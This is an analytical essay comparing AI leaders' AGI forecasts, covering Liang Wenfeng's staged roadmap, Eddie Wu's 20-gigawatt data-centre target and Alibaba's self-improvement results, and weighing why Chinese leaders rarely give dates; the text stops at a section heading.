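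Liang then described progress as a staircase, because each step uses the ones below it. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. He said this had taken models past the best people at competition mathematics and programming, but the method had then reached its limit without producing AGI. The step for 2026 was agents, which can take on more kinds of work. They rely on chain of thought, which in turn relies on a language model. He expected agents to reach a limit too, and to be unable to replace an employee even after solving every problem the method could solve.

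Continual learning comes next because it would remove that limit. A system that could learn on the job would spend its two months at the company, as a person does, and then start work. Liang was sure there was a way past this obstacle, but he said it would take time and admitted that nobody in the world had found a method that really worked. He said solving the problem might take many techniques. The research needs ideas more than chips or staff, and he compared it to a lucky dip in which anyone can reach in but nobody knows who will pull something out.

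Other researchers are less certain that a solution exists. According to ChinaTalk, Yao Shunyu, the principal AI researcher at Tencent, said at the Beijing summit in January 2026 that people asked to explore continual learning or long-term memory do not know how to do it, or whether it can be done. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had promising ideas, but he reported no result that would justify more confidence than Yao's.

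After continual learning, Liang expected self-iteration, his term for recursive self-improvement. He said a model that keeps learning would be able to do everything people can do, including the research needed to build its successor. He called this the singularity, then withdrew the word, saying that people use it out of habit because early prophets did, and that the change would be gradual and probably rather long. When an investor asked whether this meant there was no critical point, Liang agreed that there was none, but said progress would not be linear either, because AI can speed up AI research.

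Liang said that DeepSeek wanted each new model to be useful first of all to its own staff, so that they could develop the next one faster, and that AI was already a great help when it worked alongside people. The steps therefore overlap, because AI was helping to build AI before anyone had solved continual learning. Liang places AI that does the work without people at a later stage.

Liang put embodied intelligence last. He thought AI must eventually enter the physical world because ordinary people need help with things like housework and care in old age, which a computer cannot provide. But he wanted to leave robots until models could do most of the development themselves. He expected the work to be hard and tedious if DeepSeek had to build embodied intelligence first, whereas in his preferred order the staff would not even need to work overtime.

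This is a strange reason to expect the steps to come in that order, because it only explains why DeepSeek would like robots to come last. A robotics company willing to do the tedious work has no reason to wait. Liang partly acknowledged this when he called the roadmap a conjecture and "fairly ideal", and said that other people had different views that were neither right nor wrong. His case for the lower steps is stronger, because agents use chain of thought and could not have come before language models.

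Liang was also vague about which step is AGI. He said that AGI must at least be capable of continual learning. Setting robots aside, he said he hoped AGI could help him build the next version of the model, which sounds like self-iteration. After going through all the steps, including robots, he told investors that this was DeepSeek's long-term goal and what the company meant by AGI. Depending on which remark one relies on, AGI could arrive at any of the last three steps, which might be many years apart.

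### The years Liang did give

Liang called his roadmap a timetable and assigned chain of thought to 2025 and agents to 2026, but the Chinese text gives only the order of the later stages. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, wrote that the roadmap had "dates attached", without separating the dated stages from the undated ones. Extending the pattern by one stage a year would put continual learning in 2027, self-iteration in 2028 and robots in 2029. Liang did not do this, and his remark that the singularity would be long and gradual makes that schedule unlikely.

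Investors asked Liang for a timeline three times. The first asked when to expect a breakthrough in continual learning, and Liang replied that the problem had many possible solutions. Another asked when it could be solved, and he said that everyone was still searching for a method. The host then read out a question from the chat, which asked how long AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up in that time. Liang said that China should be able to match foreign models within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026. He added that this was not AGI, and moved on to the hardware.

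He gave years or periods for several other things, as the Gelonghui text records.

| What Liang was asked about or described | Time he gave in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese models that match foreign ones | One to two years, possibly during 2026 |
| Proof that the software for Chinese AI chips works well | Within a year |
| Start of training for a model about three times the size of DeepSeek's current one | End of 2026 if things went well, otherwise 2027 |
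| Enough production of Chinese AI chips | Probably not before 2029, but he doubted that the shortage would last beyond 2031 |
| Continual learning | None; "needs time" |
| Self-iteration | None; gradual and probably long |
| AGI | None |

The dated items mostly depend on methods that already work. Engineers know how to train a larger model and how to write software for a chip, so Liang could estimate how long each would take. Continual learning requires a discovery, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says he was quite honest about not knowing what the path looked like. On this reading, he gave no date for AGI because he had no basis for estimating one.

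Not knowing the method is a respectable reason for Liang to give no year, but he could have given a wide range in 2026, as he had in 2024, without claiming to know any more than he did. Hassabis also says that continual learning is missing, and he still expects AGI in two to three years. Amodei deals with his uncertainty by giving probabilities for different dates.

One remark to investors suggests that Liang may have had a rough date in mind. He said that as long as his team stayed together, other problems could make DeepSeek perhaps a year late but could not make it fail. Being late implies an expected date, but this is slight evidence, because the sentence is partly garbled in the transcript and people often talk about delay without having a schedule.

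### Yang's two directions

Yang's keynote at the January summit was mostly about engineering. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he argued that improving token efficiency and long context would lead to stronger agents. Token efficiency is how much a model learns from each token, or fragment of text, in its training data. Long context is the ability to make good use of a very large amount of text at once.

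Yang reported progress on both token efficiency and long context. A training method called Muon had doubled token efficiency, and Moonshot had used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Yang also described Kimi Linear, a design for the next generation of models. A standard model compares every token with every other, which becomes very slow as the text grows. Kimi Linear uses a method that needs less computation, and Yang said it did better than the standard one on long tasks while running six to ten times as fast. Long context matters for agents because they must keep track of what they have done, and K2 could carry out two to three hundred steps with software tools.

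Neither of these directions of improvement has an end point. A model can always learn more from each token or handle a longer text, and ChinaTalk's summary includes no threshold for AGI. On other occasions Yang has measured progress in levels of capability, from L1 to L5. Levels do not necessarily make AGI a definite point, however, because people can disagree about which level counts as AGI, as they do with OpenAI's five levels.

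Yang came closest to a statement about AGI itself when he quoted from a conversation with the chatbot Kimi in a technical talk. The passage he quoted is an argument for carrying on with AGI despite fear of it, because civilisation would otherwise have to settle for a lower ceiling on what it can achieve. The idea of raising a ceiling suggests that Yang sees AGI more as a direction than as an endpoint, but a single line quoted from a chatbot is weak evidence of his views.

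ChinaTalk's brief summary of his talk about model design includes no year for AGI. The summary is not strong evidence of what he expects, and it does not show that he has never given a date.

Yang and Liang disagree about what agents need most. Liang's example of Xiao Wang assumes that nobody could ever put two months of office life into a model's context. Yang's work on long context weakens that assumption, because a model that could read every message and document from those two months might understand the request without continual learning. Yang also said that future models would need more "taste", since one model's output is not interchangeable with another's. When an investor asked Liang about taste, he replied that AI already had enough but lacked the ability to keep learning.

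### What a staged claim can get wrong

A speaker who gives only stages cannot be proved wrong about timing, however confident he sounds. If nobody has solved continual learning by 2040, Liang could say that AI is still at the same stage. Hassabis's latest estimate, by contrast, runs out in August 2029 and will be wrong if AGI has not arrived by then.

Liang's order of stages would be wrong if agents with long contexts began to replace employees without learning on the job, if a model that still lacked continual learning designed and trained its successor without human help, or if robots that could do general housework came on sale before models could learn continually or build their successors. Any of these could happen within a few years, so the order could be proved wrong sooner than the range he gave in 2024, which does not end until 2034.

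Claims about stages can also contradict one another. At the January summit Tang Jie, the chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, said that AI must learn to combine sight, sound and other senses before it can carry out long tasks and so do a whole job, and that embodiment would come after that. Liang also puts embodiment late, but he regards the senses as an add-on that the main line of research can do without for now. Tang will have been wrong about the order if AI takes over whole office jobs while it still works almost entirely in text, and Liang will have been wrong if agents make no further progress until they can see and hear well.

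The order of the steps may be hard to check, because it is unclear when each one is complete. Liang says that continual learning is a problem with many partial solutions, and that self-iteration has no critical point. If a model with a crude form of memory made a large contribution to the design of the next one, Liang could say that continual learning had come first, as he predicted, and a critic could say that the memory was too crude to count. A date is easier to check because everyone can agree on when the year has ended, even if they disagree about whether a system is AGI.

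Liang's stages have no years, but they still bear on other people's dates because his minimum for AGI is a system that can keep learning. If OpenAI has a system by 31 December 2026 that Altman calls AGI but that cannot learn on the job, Altman will have met his own deadline, but Liang will have grounds to say that AGI has not arrived.

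## Eddie Wu's stages to superintelligence and his targets for 2032

Eddie Wu is harder to classify than Liang or Yang because he talks openly about superintelligence, but the year he names is for his data centres. He set out his views in speeches at Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou in September 2025 and September 2026. Each included a target for 2032, and in November 2026 he told investors he might have to lower the more recent one.

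### The road to superintelligence in the 2025 speech

In September 2024 Wu said the world was still in the early stages of the AGI transformation, according to Alizila's *AliViews* (2024), on Alibaba's news site. A year later he was much bolder, saying that AGI, a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, "now appears inevitable", according to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). He called AGI a new beginning because AI would go on to become artificial superintelligence (ASI), which surpasses people and can improve itself. He expected AGI to free people from 80% of routine work, and ASI to solve problems in medicine, energy and interstellar travel.

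Calling AGI inevitable is a strong claim that it will come, but it doesn't give a date. Someone who expected AGI in 2080 could also call it inevitable. Liang's "within our lifetimes" at least sets an outer limit.

Wu described three stages on the way to ASI. In the first, AI learns from people. The internet had turned nearly all human knowledge into digital text, and models trained on that text learned to converse and to reason in several steps. In the second, AI assists people by breaking a goal into smaller tasks and using software or physical devices to carry them out. Wu said AI was at this stage in 2025, although most agents could still handle only short, standard tasks. He thought AI had to get better at coding to reach AGI, because an agent that can write and test its own programs can in theory build whatever a longer task requires.

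In the third stage, AI improves itself and surpasses people. Wu said this would require raw data from the physical world and self-learning. He gave the example of a car company's chief executive, who plans next year's model from customer surveys and internal discussions. An AI system that has only the surveys is working from second-hand information, but Wu argued that with all the underlying data about the vehicle, it could design a far better car than any human team. In self-learning, models build their own training systems, redesign their own architecture and adjust their parameters after every interaction. Wu called the result of countless such cycles the early form of ASI.

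This third stage combines continual learning and recursive self-improvement, which Liang treats as separate steps. Liang also wants to leave the physical world until models can do most of the development themselves, whereas Wu thinks AI needs data from the physical world to surpass people at all. If a model that had learned almost entirely from text and code became better than human researchers in every field, that would disprove Wu's account but not Liang's.

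It is unclear where AGI belongs among Wu's stages. His September speech did not assign it to one, but zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost that at a conference in Wuzhen that November he named the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI. If the middle stage was the same on both occasions, Wu was saying in September that AI had already entered the AGI stage, while still describing AGI as something to come. He may have shortened the scheme for a different audience.

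Wu said Alibaba was carrying out a three-year plan to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI infrastructure, with "more to follow". KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) reports that the company had announced the plan in February 2025, seven months before his speech about ASI. He also expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres around the world to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which he called the first year of the generative AI era. That is growth of about 26% a year. He did not say how much energy they used in 2022, so the expected use in 2032 cannot be calculated from his speech.

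### Larger numbers in 2026

On 22 September 2026 Wu set an absolute target of more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for Alibaba Cloud's data centres by 2032. Capacity is the power that data centres can draw at one time, whereas his other target is for energy, which is what they use over a period. If both targets describe the same plan, and the data centres use the same share of their capacity in 2022 and 2032, Alibaba had about 2 gigawatts in 2022.

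China as a whole had roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to McKinsey figures in The Daily Upside's *Can Alibaba Become a Serious Hyperscaler?*. Goldman Sachs and others put Alibaba Cloud's current capacity at about 4 to 6 gigawatts, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭首要给20GW“找工作*, a commentary on the speech. Alibaba would therefore need three to five times its current capacity to reach 20 gigawatts.

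Wu also announced plans for Qwen models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Alibaba's flagship at the time, Qwen3.8-Max, had 2.4 trillion (Khaleej Times, *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%*, 2026). Alibaba (2026) said in its press release that Qwen 4 was in training and that Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 would reach the larger sizes, but gave no dates for them. Wu described the bigger models as a move towards ASI. He said the technical path to ASI was gradually becoming clear (The Paper, *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW*, 2026), much as he had said in 2025.

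Wu put the total volume of what he called machine thinking at less than 3% of all human thinking and predicted that it would eventually be more than 1,000 times as large as human thinking. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that he also said machines would do 99.9% of all thinking. The two forecasts are equivalent, because 1,000 units of machine thinking for every unit of human thinking gives machines a 99.9% share. Starting from 3%, the ratio of machine to human thinking would have to increase more than 33,000-fold.

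Wu gave no year for this forecast, and 2032 is an implausible date for it. Even if every company in the world expanded its data centres as fast as Alibaba plans to, better chips and models would have to supply a further 7,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase within six years. Readers could still infer that date from Alibaba's release, which puts the figure just before the 2032 target and joins the two with the words "With this in mind". Like Altman's forecast about intellectual capacity inside data centres, Wu's lacks a unit of measurement.

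Despite these large numbers, Wu was modest about current AI. "The truly groundbreaking products of the Machine Intelligence era have not yet arrived," he said. He compared the present to 1882, when Thomas Edison built the Pearl Street power station in New York and people used electricity mainly to replace candles and oil lamps. Washing machines and air conditioners came later. Wu likens AI coding to the light bulb because it mostly does work that people could already do. He spoke less than three weeks after OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

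### Thirty-three rounds of self-improvement

Alibaba also reported early results on recursive self-improvement, which belongs to Wu's third stage. Over about a month, Qwen3.8-Max designed training procedures, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed its own errors. It completed 33 cycles, and the updated model scored 45 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, up from 40 for the earlier version.

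李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, attributes the five points not to self-improvement alone but to a combination of self-improvement, post-training (further training after a model's main training run) and related techniques. Accounts differ on how much people were involved. 李 describes zero human participation, and Alibaba called the runs fully automated, but Khaleej Times reports Wu as saying that human involvement was limited. 李 calls the 33 rounds "effective", which leaves open how many others failed.

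If the 33 cycles produced the whole gain, each added about 0.15 points on average. The trend matters more than the average, because recursive self-improvement is supposed to speed up as better models get better at improving their successors. Alibaba published only the first and last scores, so readers can't tell whether later cycles added more than earlier ones.

In a separate test, the model worked on part of a chip for more than 60 hours, made more than 10,000 calls to chip-design software and reduced its area by 42%. These are the company's own figures. Amodei expects AI to do well first at tasks like these, because a computer can measure the result. Wu's third stage also requires raw data from the physical world, which neither result involves.

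### The capacity target and the five questions

Wu's 20-gigawatt target does better than most statements about AGI on five criteria: what will arrive, by when, with what probability, on what conditions, and whether an outsider could check it. The target is a physical quantity with a unit. Its wording is slightly ambiguous, since "operated by Alibaba Cloud" could include partners' buildings and "by 2032" could mean the start or the end of the year.

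Wu gave no probability. He said in September that supply-chain shortages were already limiting growth. In mid-November the United States announced rules against Chinese companies renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, and part of Alibaba's 20-gigawatt target depended on expansion in regions such as South-East Asia, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*. On 19 November, two months after announcing the target, Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower it and might also reduce its capital spending somewhat, as TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports.

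Outsiders can check the capacity target, but only approximately. Data centres are hard to hide, and Alibaba publishes accounts as a listed company, but analysts' estimates of its present capacity range from 4 to 6 gigawatts. Alibaba could also reach the target without superintelligence ever arriving, or miss it even if another laboratory built superintelligence in 2030.

### Whether the target implies a date for superintelligence

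People often infer beliefs from spending, and Wu may have revealed an expectation about superintelligence that he did not state. The argument would go like this:

1. Alibaba really intends to build more than 20 gigawatts by 2032.
2. That much capacity will pay for itself only if AI does far more by then than it does now.
3. Only AGI or superintelligence could do that much more.
4. Wu chose the size and the year of the target for this reason.
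5. Wu therefore expects AGI or superintelligence by about 2032.

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least until November. Alibaba's capital spending in the three months to September 2026 was 50.5 billion yuan, 60% more than a year earlier, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. That was well above the average of about 32 billion a quarter that the three-year plan implies.

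One objection to the second and third premises is that demand from ordinary cloud customers would justify the same building. In its June-quarter results, Alibaba reported that cloud revenue from outside customers had grown by 45%. Even after the American rules, Wu expected the cloud business to grow by 30% to 45% in the next financial year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). If capacity grew by 30% a year for six years from today's 4 to 6 gigawatts, it would reach between 19 and 29 gigawatts. Revenue and capacity do not grow at the same rate, because chips improve and prices fall, but by this calculation several more years of growth at the lower end of Wu's guidance would be enough to meet the target.

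ITPro's *Alibaba Cloud eyes European gains in global infrastructure build-out* (2026) links part of the planned expansion to customers who want their data held locally, and lists new sites in Finland, Türkiye and the Netherlands. When Wu announced the energy target in 2025, Morningstar read it as a sign of strong future cloud revenue.

The second premise partly survives the objection. Six years of growth at 30% is a lot, and much of the demand is for AI, so Wu must expect AI to keep becoming more useful. The TMTPost commentary, whose title says Wu must first "find work" for his 20 gigawatts, raises the question of who will pay for the electricity and depreciation. But better agents in every office could provide that work without being AGI, so the third premise fails.

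The best evidence for the fourth premise is in the 2025 speech, where Wu said that investment on this scale would help "welcome the era of ASI". KrASIA paraphrased him as saying that energy use would grow tenfold to meet the arrival of that era, which comes closer to giving a date than he did. In the transcript, the spending helps bring about superintelligence, which could happen long after 2032. By 2026 he was giving a different reason for the 20-gigawatt target, which, in the wording Mint (2026) quotes, was for "fueling the industry's exponentially rising demand for AI".

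Ordinary business planning can explain why Wu chose 2032. His 2025 target uses 2022 as its baseline, and 2032 is ten years later. Microsoft also reportedly plans to expand from 12 to 38 gigawatts by 2032, which suggests that the year is a common planning horizon for data centres. Wu expects only five or six very large AI clouds to survive worldwide, which would give his company a reason to build early whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

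Wu responded to the American rules by warning that he might cut the capacity target because chips had become harder to obtain. He kept the goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in the 2031 financial year, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01, and gave no sign that he had changed his mind about when superintelligence would come.

Wu may still be sincere. In a guest column for ChinaTalk, Afra argues that he is a believer, noting that he rarely speaks in public and that no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before. ChinaTalk's introduction agrees that he seemed sincere, but says that the growth of the cloud business and investors' enthusiasm for AI spending better explain the change of tone. Wu could have chosen 20 gigawatts out of belief or opportunism, and whether he expected superintelligence in 2030 or in 2050.

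Spending that made sense only if superintelligence was near would be better evidence, for example if Alibaba turned away paying customers to keep its chips for research. Wu described a decision slightly like this in November, when he said the flagship chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design unit, would go first to developing models at Alibaba and its closest partners, while the company bought more chips from other makers to run models for users. But better models also attract cloud customers, so he could have made the same choice with no date for superintelligence in mind.

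## How large the difference is, and what could explain it

Wu gave a year for his data centres but not for superintelligence, so he looks more like Liang and Yang than like the leaders of the American companies. The table applies the five questions to two statements by each of the six men, with one column per question. Hassabis is grouped with the Americans because Google owns DeepMind, the lab he co-founded.

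| Speaker and date | What will arrive | By when | Probability | Conditions | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI | 20 January 2029 | "Probably" | None | Partly; his definitions vary |
| Altman, August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | No figure | None in the interview; he later tied OpenAI's pace to safety work | Hardly; he decides |
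| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | No figure | None | Only if it came before 2026 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Powerful AI | Early 2036 | About 90% | None; the other 10% allows for disasters such as a war over Taiwan | Mostly, in 2036 |
| Hassabis, December 2025 | AGI | End of 2030 to end of 2035 | "Could" | None in the reported remark | Partly |
| Hassabis, August 2026 | AGI | August 2028 to August 2029 | "Could" | Continual learning and other missing abilities | Partly |
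| Liang, July 2024 | AGI | Two, five or ten years; within our lifetimes | No figure | None | Barely |
| Liang, May 2026 | Continual learning, then AI that builds its successor, then robots | No year | No figure | Each step needs the one below | Only the order |
| Wu, September 2025 | AGI, then superintelligence | No year | "Inevitable", for AGI | Physical-world data and self-learning, for superintelligence | Hardly |
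| Wu, September 2026 | More than 20 gigawatts of data centres | 2032 | No figure | Supply of chips | Yes, roughly |
| Yang, on the name Moonshot AI | AGI, as a "moonshot" | No year | No figure | None | No |
| Yang, January 2026 | Stronger agents | No year | No figure | Better token efficiency and long context | Only the engineering results |

The two groups clearly differ only on when AGI will arrive. All six American statements contain a year or a range of years. Two of the six Chinese statements do, and one of those is about data centres.

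On the other questions the groups overlap. Amodei is the only one to give a numerical probability, and Wu makes the most confident statement about AGI. Hassabis and Liang both think continual learning has to come before AGI. When an American leader's date arrives, outsiders can ask whether AGI has too, but Altman can decide for himself whether his internal system counts. Wu's target is the easiest for outsiders to confirm.

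Nothing in the table suggests that the Chinese leaders expect AGI later. Liang's middle figure in 2024 was five years, which points to July 2029. That date is within Hassabis's latest range and five months after the end of the range to which Amodei gave even odds. The Chinese and American leaders among these six differ in how readily they name a year, and the Chinese leaders have named too few years to compare the two groups' dates.

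Some of the years American leaders predict are also less informative than they look. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, complained that Amodei had predicted something very like AGI in two to three years and 20 months later was still saying two to three years.

### Leaders who do not fit

Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, looked at a wider group of Chinese technology leaders and found that they talk about AGI openly and often, but without the "shockingly fast timelines" of their American counterparts. Chan does not claim that they give no timelines, and some of them do.

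Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese search and AI company Baidu, told a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. NBC Bay Area contrasted this with Altman's remark in January that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future". Of the two, only Li gave a number. His forecast sets an earliest date for AGI, whereas most American forecasts set a latest one. It will be wrong if AGI arrives before May 2034, but no delay can disprove it.

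In September 2025, Altman made what *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) called his boldest prediction yet about superintelligence. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, responded a few days later that superintelligence was too vague a concept to tie to a timeline. But he also thought it might exist by 2030 and surpass people only in some respects, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. Zhang's objection is not specific to Chinese leaders, since Altman has similarly complained that AGI is a sloppy term.

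Talking in stages isn't especially Chinese either. Zhipu's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, said in 2025 that his company follows the five levels OpenAI introduced, according to TechNode's *It takes at least five years to understand any industry* (2025). Yan Junjie, the founder of another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, has described a route to AGI through models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images, but Chan doesn't mention him giving a year.

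Two Chinese researchers have been more definite. At the Beijing summit in January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu said that a new paradigm, a way to gain the same intelligence from less investment, would "definitely emerge" that year, though he wasn't sure his own team would find it. In 2025 a senior researcher at DeepSeek warned that AI could take over human work in the next 10 to 20 years, which implies 2035 to 2045. Chan calls this a rare warning.

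There are exceptions in the United States as well. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies claiming AGI milestones for themselves were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was 10% economic growth. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", but gave no year. Yet Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. His prediction was about automation rather than AGI, but it is hard to imagine that much automation without something close to AGI. Nadella and Suleyman evidently differ as much in their willingness to name years as Altman and Liang do, even though they work at the same company.

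### Lin Junyang's estimate

The most precise Chinese forecast of 2026 was about competition with the United States. At the January summit, the moderator asked several speakers how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, or between January 2029 and January 2031. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question", because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging. He cited American advantages in computing power and willingness to take risks. When the moderator asked again for a number, Lin said 20%, which he considered "already very optimistic".

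Lin's answer has a date, a probability and an outcome that outsiders could debate with some evidence, so it does better on the five questions than most American forecasts of AGI. In it, he doesn't say when AGI will arrive. If Hassabis's latest range is right, AGI will arrive before or near the start of Lin's period, and by Lin's estimate an American company would be much more likely than a Chinese one to develop it.

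Lin first listed obstacles, and he gave a probability only because he was asked again. The moderator chose the period of three to five years. Some of the difference between the two countries may therefore come from interviewers, who ask American leaders for a date at almost every appearance.

### How far to trust the comparison

Lin's estimate also varies between reports. ChinaTalk translates it as 20%. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives "less than 20 percent", and Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) gives "within 20%" and attributes it to the leaders in general. The Decoder also reports that Yao Shunyu of Tencent called three to five years a realistic time for China to catch up. In ChinaTalk's version, the period again came from the moderator, and Yao said the probability was "quite high".

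Wu's statement that AGI is inevitable, the most confident entry in the table, has a similar problem. It may be partly a report of what other people believe. In the Chinese text that Chan prints and translates, AGI is something "the industry now regards as a matter of certainty". The English version that says AGI "now appears inevitable" leaves out the industry.

A larger bias comes from how many interviews each leader gives. Suppose that any leader, in either country, names a year for AGI in one interview out of five. The chance that he has named at least one year is 36% after two interviews and about 99% after 20. Altman would then have several dates on record, while a founder who rarely gives interviews would probably have none, even if both were equally willing to name one.

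Six people are also very few. If three of the six name a year and nationality has nothing to do with it, all three would come from the American companies one time in 20, since there are 20 ways to choose three people from six. If Liang's answer of 2024 counts, four of the six have named a year or a range for AGI, and the four would include all three Americans by chance one time in five. Even these odds overstate the evidence for a national difference, because the six are not a random sample and are interesting partly because of the contrast between them.

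Even so, the difference is probably real, because Chan saw it in a wider group and it holds in 2026 for leaders who had plenty of time to speak. But it is a difference in how often leaders give a date for AGI, and any explanation has to account for exceptions on both sides, including Robin Li and Satya Nadella.

### A later expected date

Perhaps Chinese leaders expect AGI later. If so, they should give later dates than the Americans whenever they give any. Robin Li's ten years or more and the DeepSeek researcher's 10 to 20 years fit this explanation well. According to Chan, Amodei said in the same year as the researcher's warning that AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs in one to five years.

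Afra's *Topology of "China AI"* suggests that few people in China genuinely believe in AGI, in the sense of superintelligence, and that many founders use the term because it brings prestige and government subsidies. H, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company, agreed and said that Liang was perhaps the only person in the industry truly committed to it. But Afra has elsewhere described Wu as a believer too, so Liang may not be the only one.

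If Chinese leaders avoid dating AGI because they don't believe in it, Liang, who does, should be willing to give a date. He offered two, five or ten years in 2024, but gave no date in 2026, when he was raising money for AGI research and had more reason than ever to discuss it.

A belief that AGI is far off can explain why Chinese dates are late, but it can't by itself explain why they are missing, because people who expect a long wait can still give an estimate. Robin Li said he expected a long wait, and the commenter who criticised Amodei cites a survey in which the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, gave even odds of AGI by 2081.

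Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may explain the difference better than a belief that it will arrive later. Chan's first explanation for the lack of urgency in China is doubt about whether today's methods lead to AGI at all. Someone who trusts scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power, can estimate a year for AGI by extending the trend. Liang told investors that he saw no ceiling to scaling, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. But he also thinks AGI needs continual learning, for which nobody has a working method, and a trend can't be used to predict when someone will find one.

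### Too little computing power

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and their leaders often mention it. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang called it the biggest constraint and said China's main disadvantage was access to resources, not technical knowledge. Lin thought American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's, and Liang's figure of about a twentieth is within that range. Lin added that American companies put a huge part of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, while his team used most of its own just to deliver what it had promised.

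Uncertainty about chip supply could explain the difference. Chinese leaders may have views about AGI but be unable to turn them into a schedule for their own companies, because they don't know how many chips they will have next year.

The gap in computing power is less of an obstacle to dating AGI than it sounds, because it can be converted into a delay. The moderator of the January summit said that computing power at every leading model company grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power is one year behind, one with a twentieth is about 16 months behind, and one with a hundredth is two years behind. These delays agree closely with Liang's estimate that China could match foreign models in one to two years. If the gap stays the same, a Chinese leader could take an American forecast he believed and add two years.

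The gap may change. If American companies grew tenfold a year and Chinese ones only fivefold, the ratio between them would double every year, and forecasting AGI would depend on forecasting chip supply. Liang expected the shortage of Chinese AI chips to end between about 2029 and 2031.

He says research on continual learning hardly needs chips, so a shortage of computing power cannot be the reason he gave no year for that step. A shortage could still affect the later steps, since training models that build their successors would presumably take a lot of computing power.

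The explanation also fits Wu poorly. Alibaba has more computing power than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and it had published a capacity plan that ran to 2032. If a shortage of chips kept Chinese leaders from naming years, Wu should have found it easiest to name one, but he was no more specific about AGI than Yang. A chip shortage in China also doesn't prevent anyone from estimating when an American laboratory will reach AGI.

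### Political risk

H told Afra that DeepSeek needs approval for its external communications from the propaganda department of the Communist Party committee in Hangzhou, where it is based. He attributed this more to regions competing and guarding their successful companies than to control from Beijing. H doesn't speak for DeepSeek, and Afra could find no article confirming another story H told about Liang, so the claim needs some caution. If it is true, a founder in Liang's position has to consider how officials will interpret any date he gives for AGI.

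It isn't obvious why naming a year for AGI would be dangerous. AGI is not a taboo subject, and Chan points out that if Beijing wanted to hide it, officials would probably stop company leaders from using the term so often. Yan Junjie talks about AGI on podcasts, and Premier Li Qiang still included him in a meeting in early 2026. The risk would have to come from the year itself, perhaps because a date for AGI sounds like a date for mass unemployment. But the DeepSeek researcher warned about jobs in public, which suggests that any limit on such talk is not very strict.

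If a leader feared officials, he would be more careful as his company became more important, and he would speak more freely in private. Liang's record fits the first prediction. He gave his range in July 2024, before DeepSeek was famous, and no one has reported a later one from him.

Liang's closed meeting with investors in May 2026 is evidence against the second explanation. Investors asked him three times about the timing of continual learning or AGI, and he named no year, although he was candid about other subjects. He said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which is a much riskier admission for a Chinese company than a guess about AGI. He also said that China had far too many companies building foundation models, and that half of his core researchers were labelling data. He gave timescales for other problems, saying that the shortage of high-quality data would be under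 reasonable control "within a year" and that talent shortages in a new industry last two or three years.

The test is imperfect because the transcript is unconfirmed and Liang, who was speaking to a group of investors, may have guessed that one of them would talk. But ChinaTalk reports that he was furious about the leak, which suggests he expected privacy. If the transcript is roughly accurate, public caution alone does not explain his silence. It may still partly explain Wu's or Yang's, because no comparable record of what either man says in private has come out.

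Fear of embarrassment is a related explanation, but it predicts that American leaders would be the more cautious ones. H said that leading figures in Chinese AI rarely face public criticism, because large companies don't challenge them and local governments treat them as dignitaries. American leaders post on X, where anyone can reply with their old predictions. A missed date should therefore embarrass Altman more than Liang, yet Altman is the one who keeps giving dates.

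### Few public appearances

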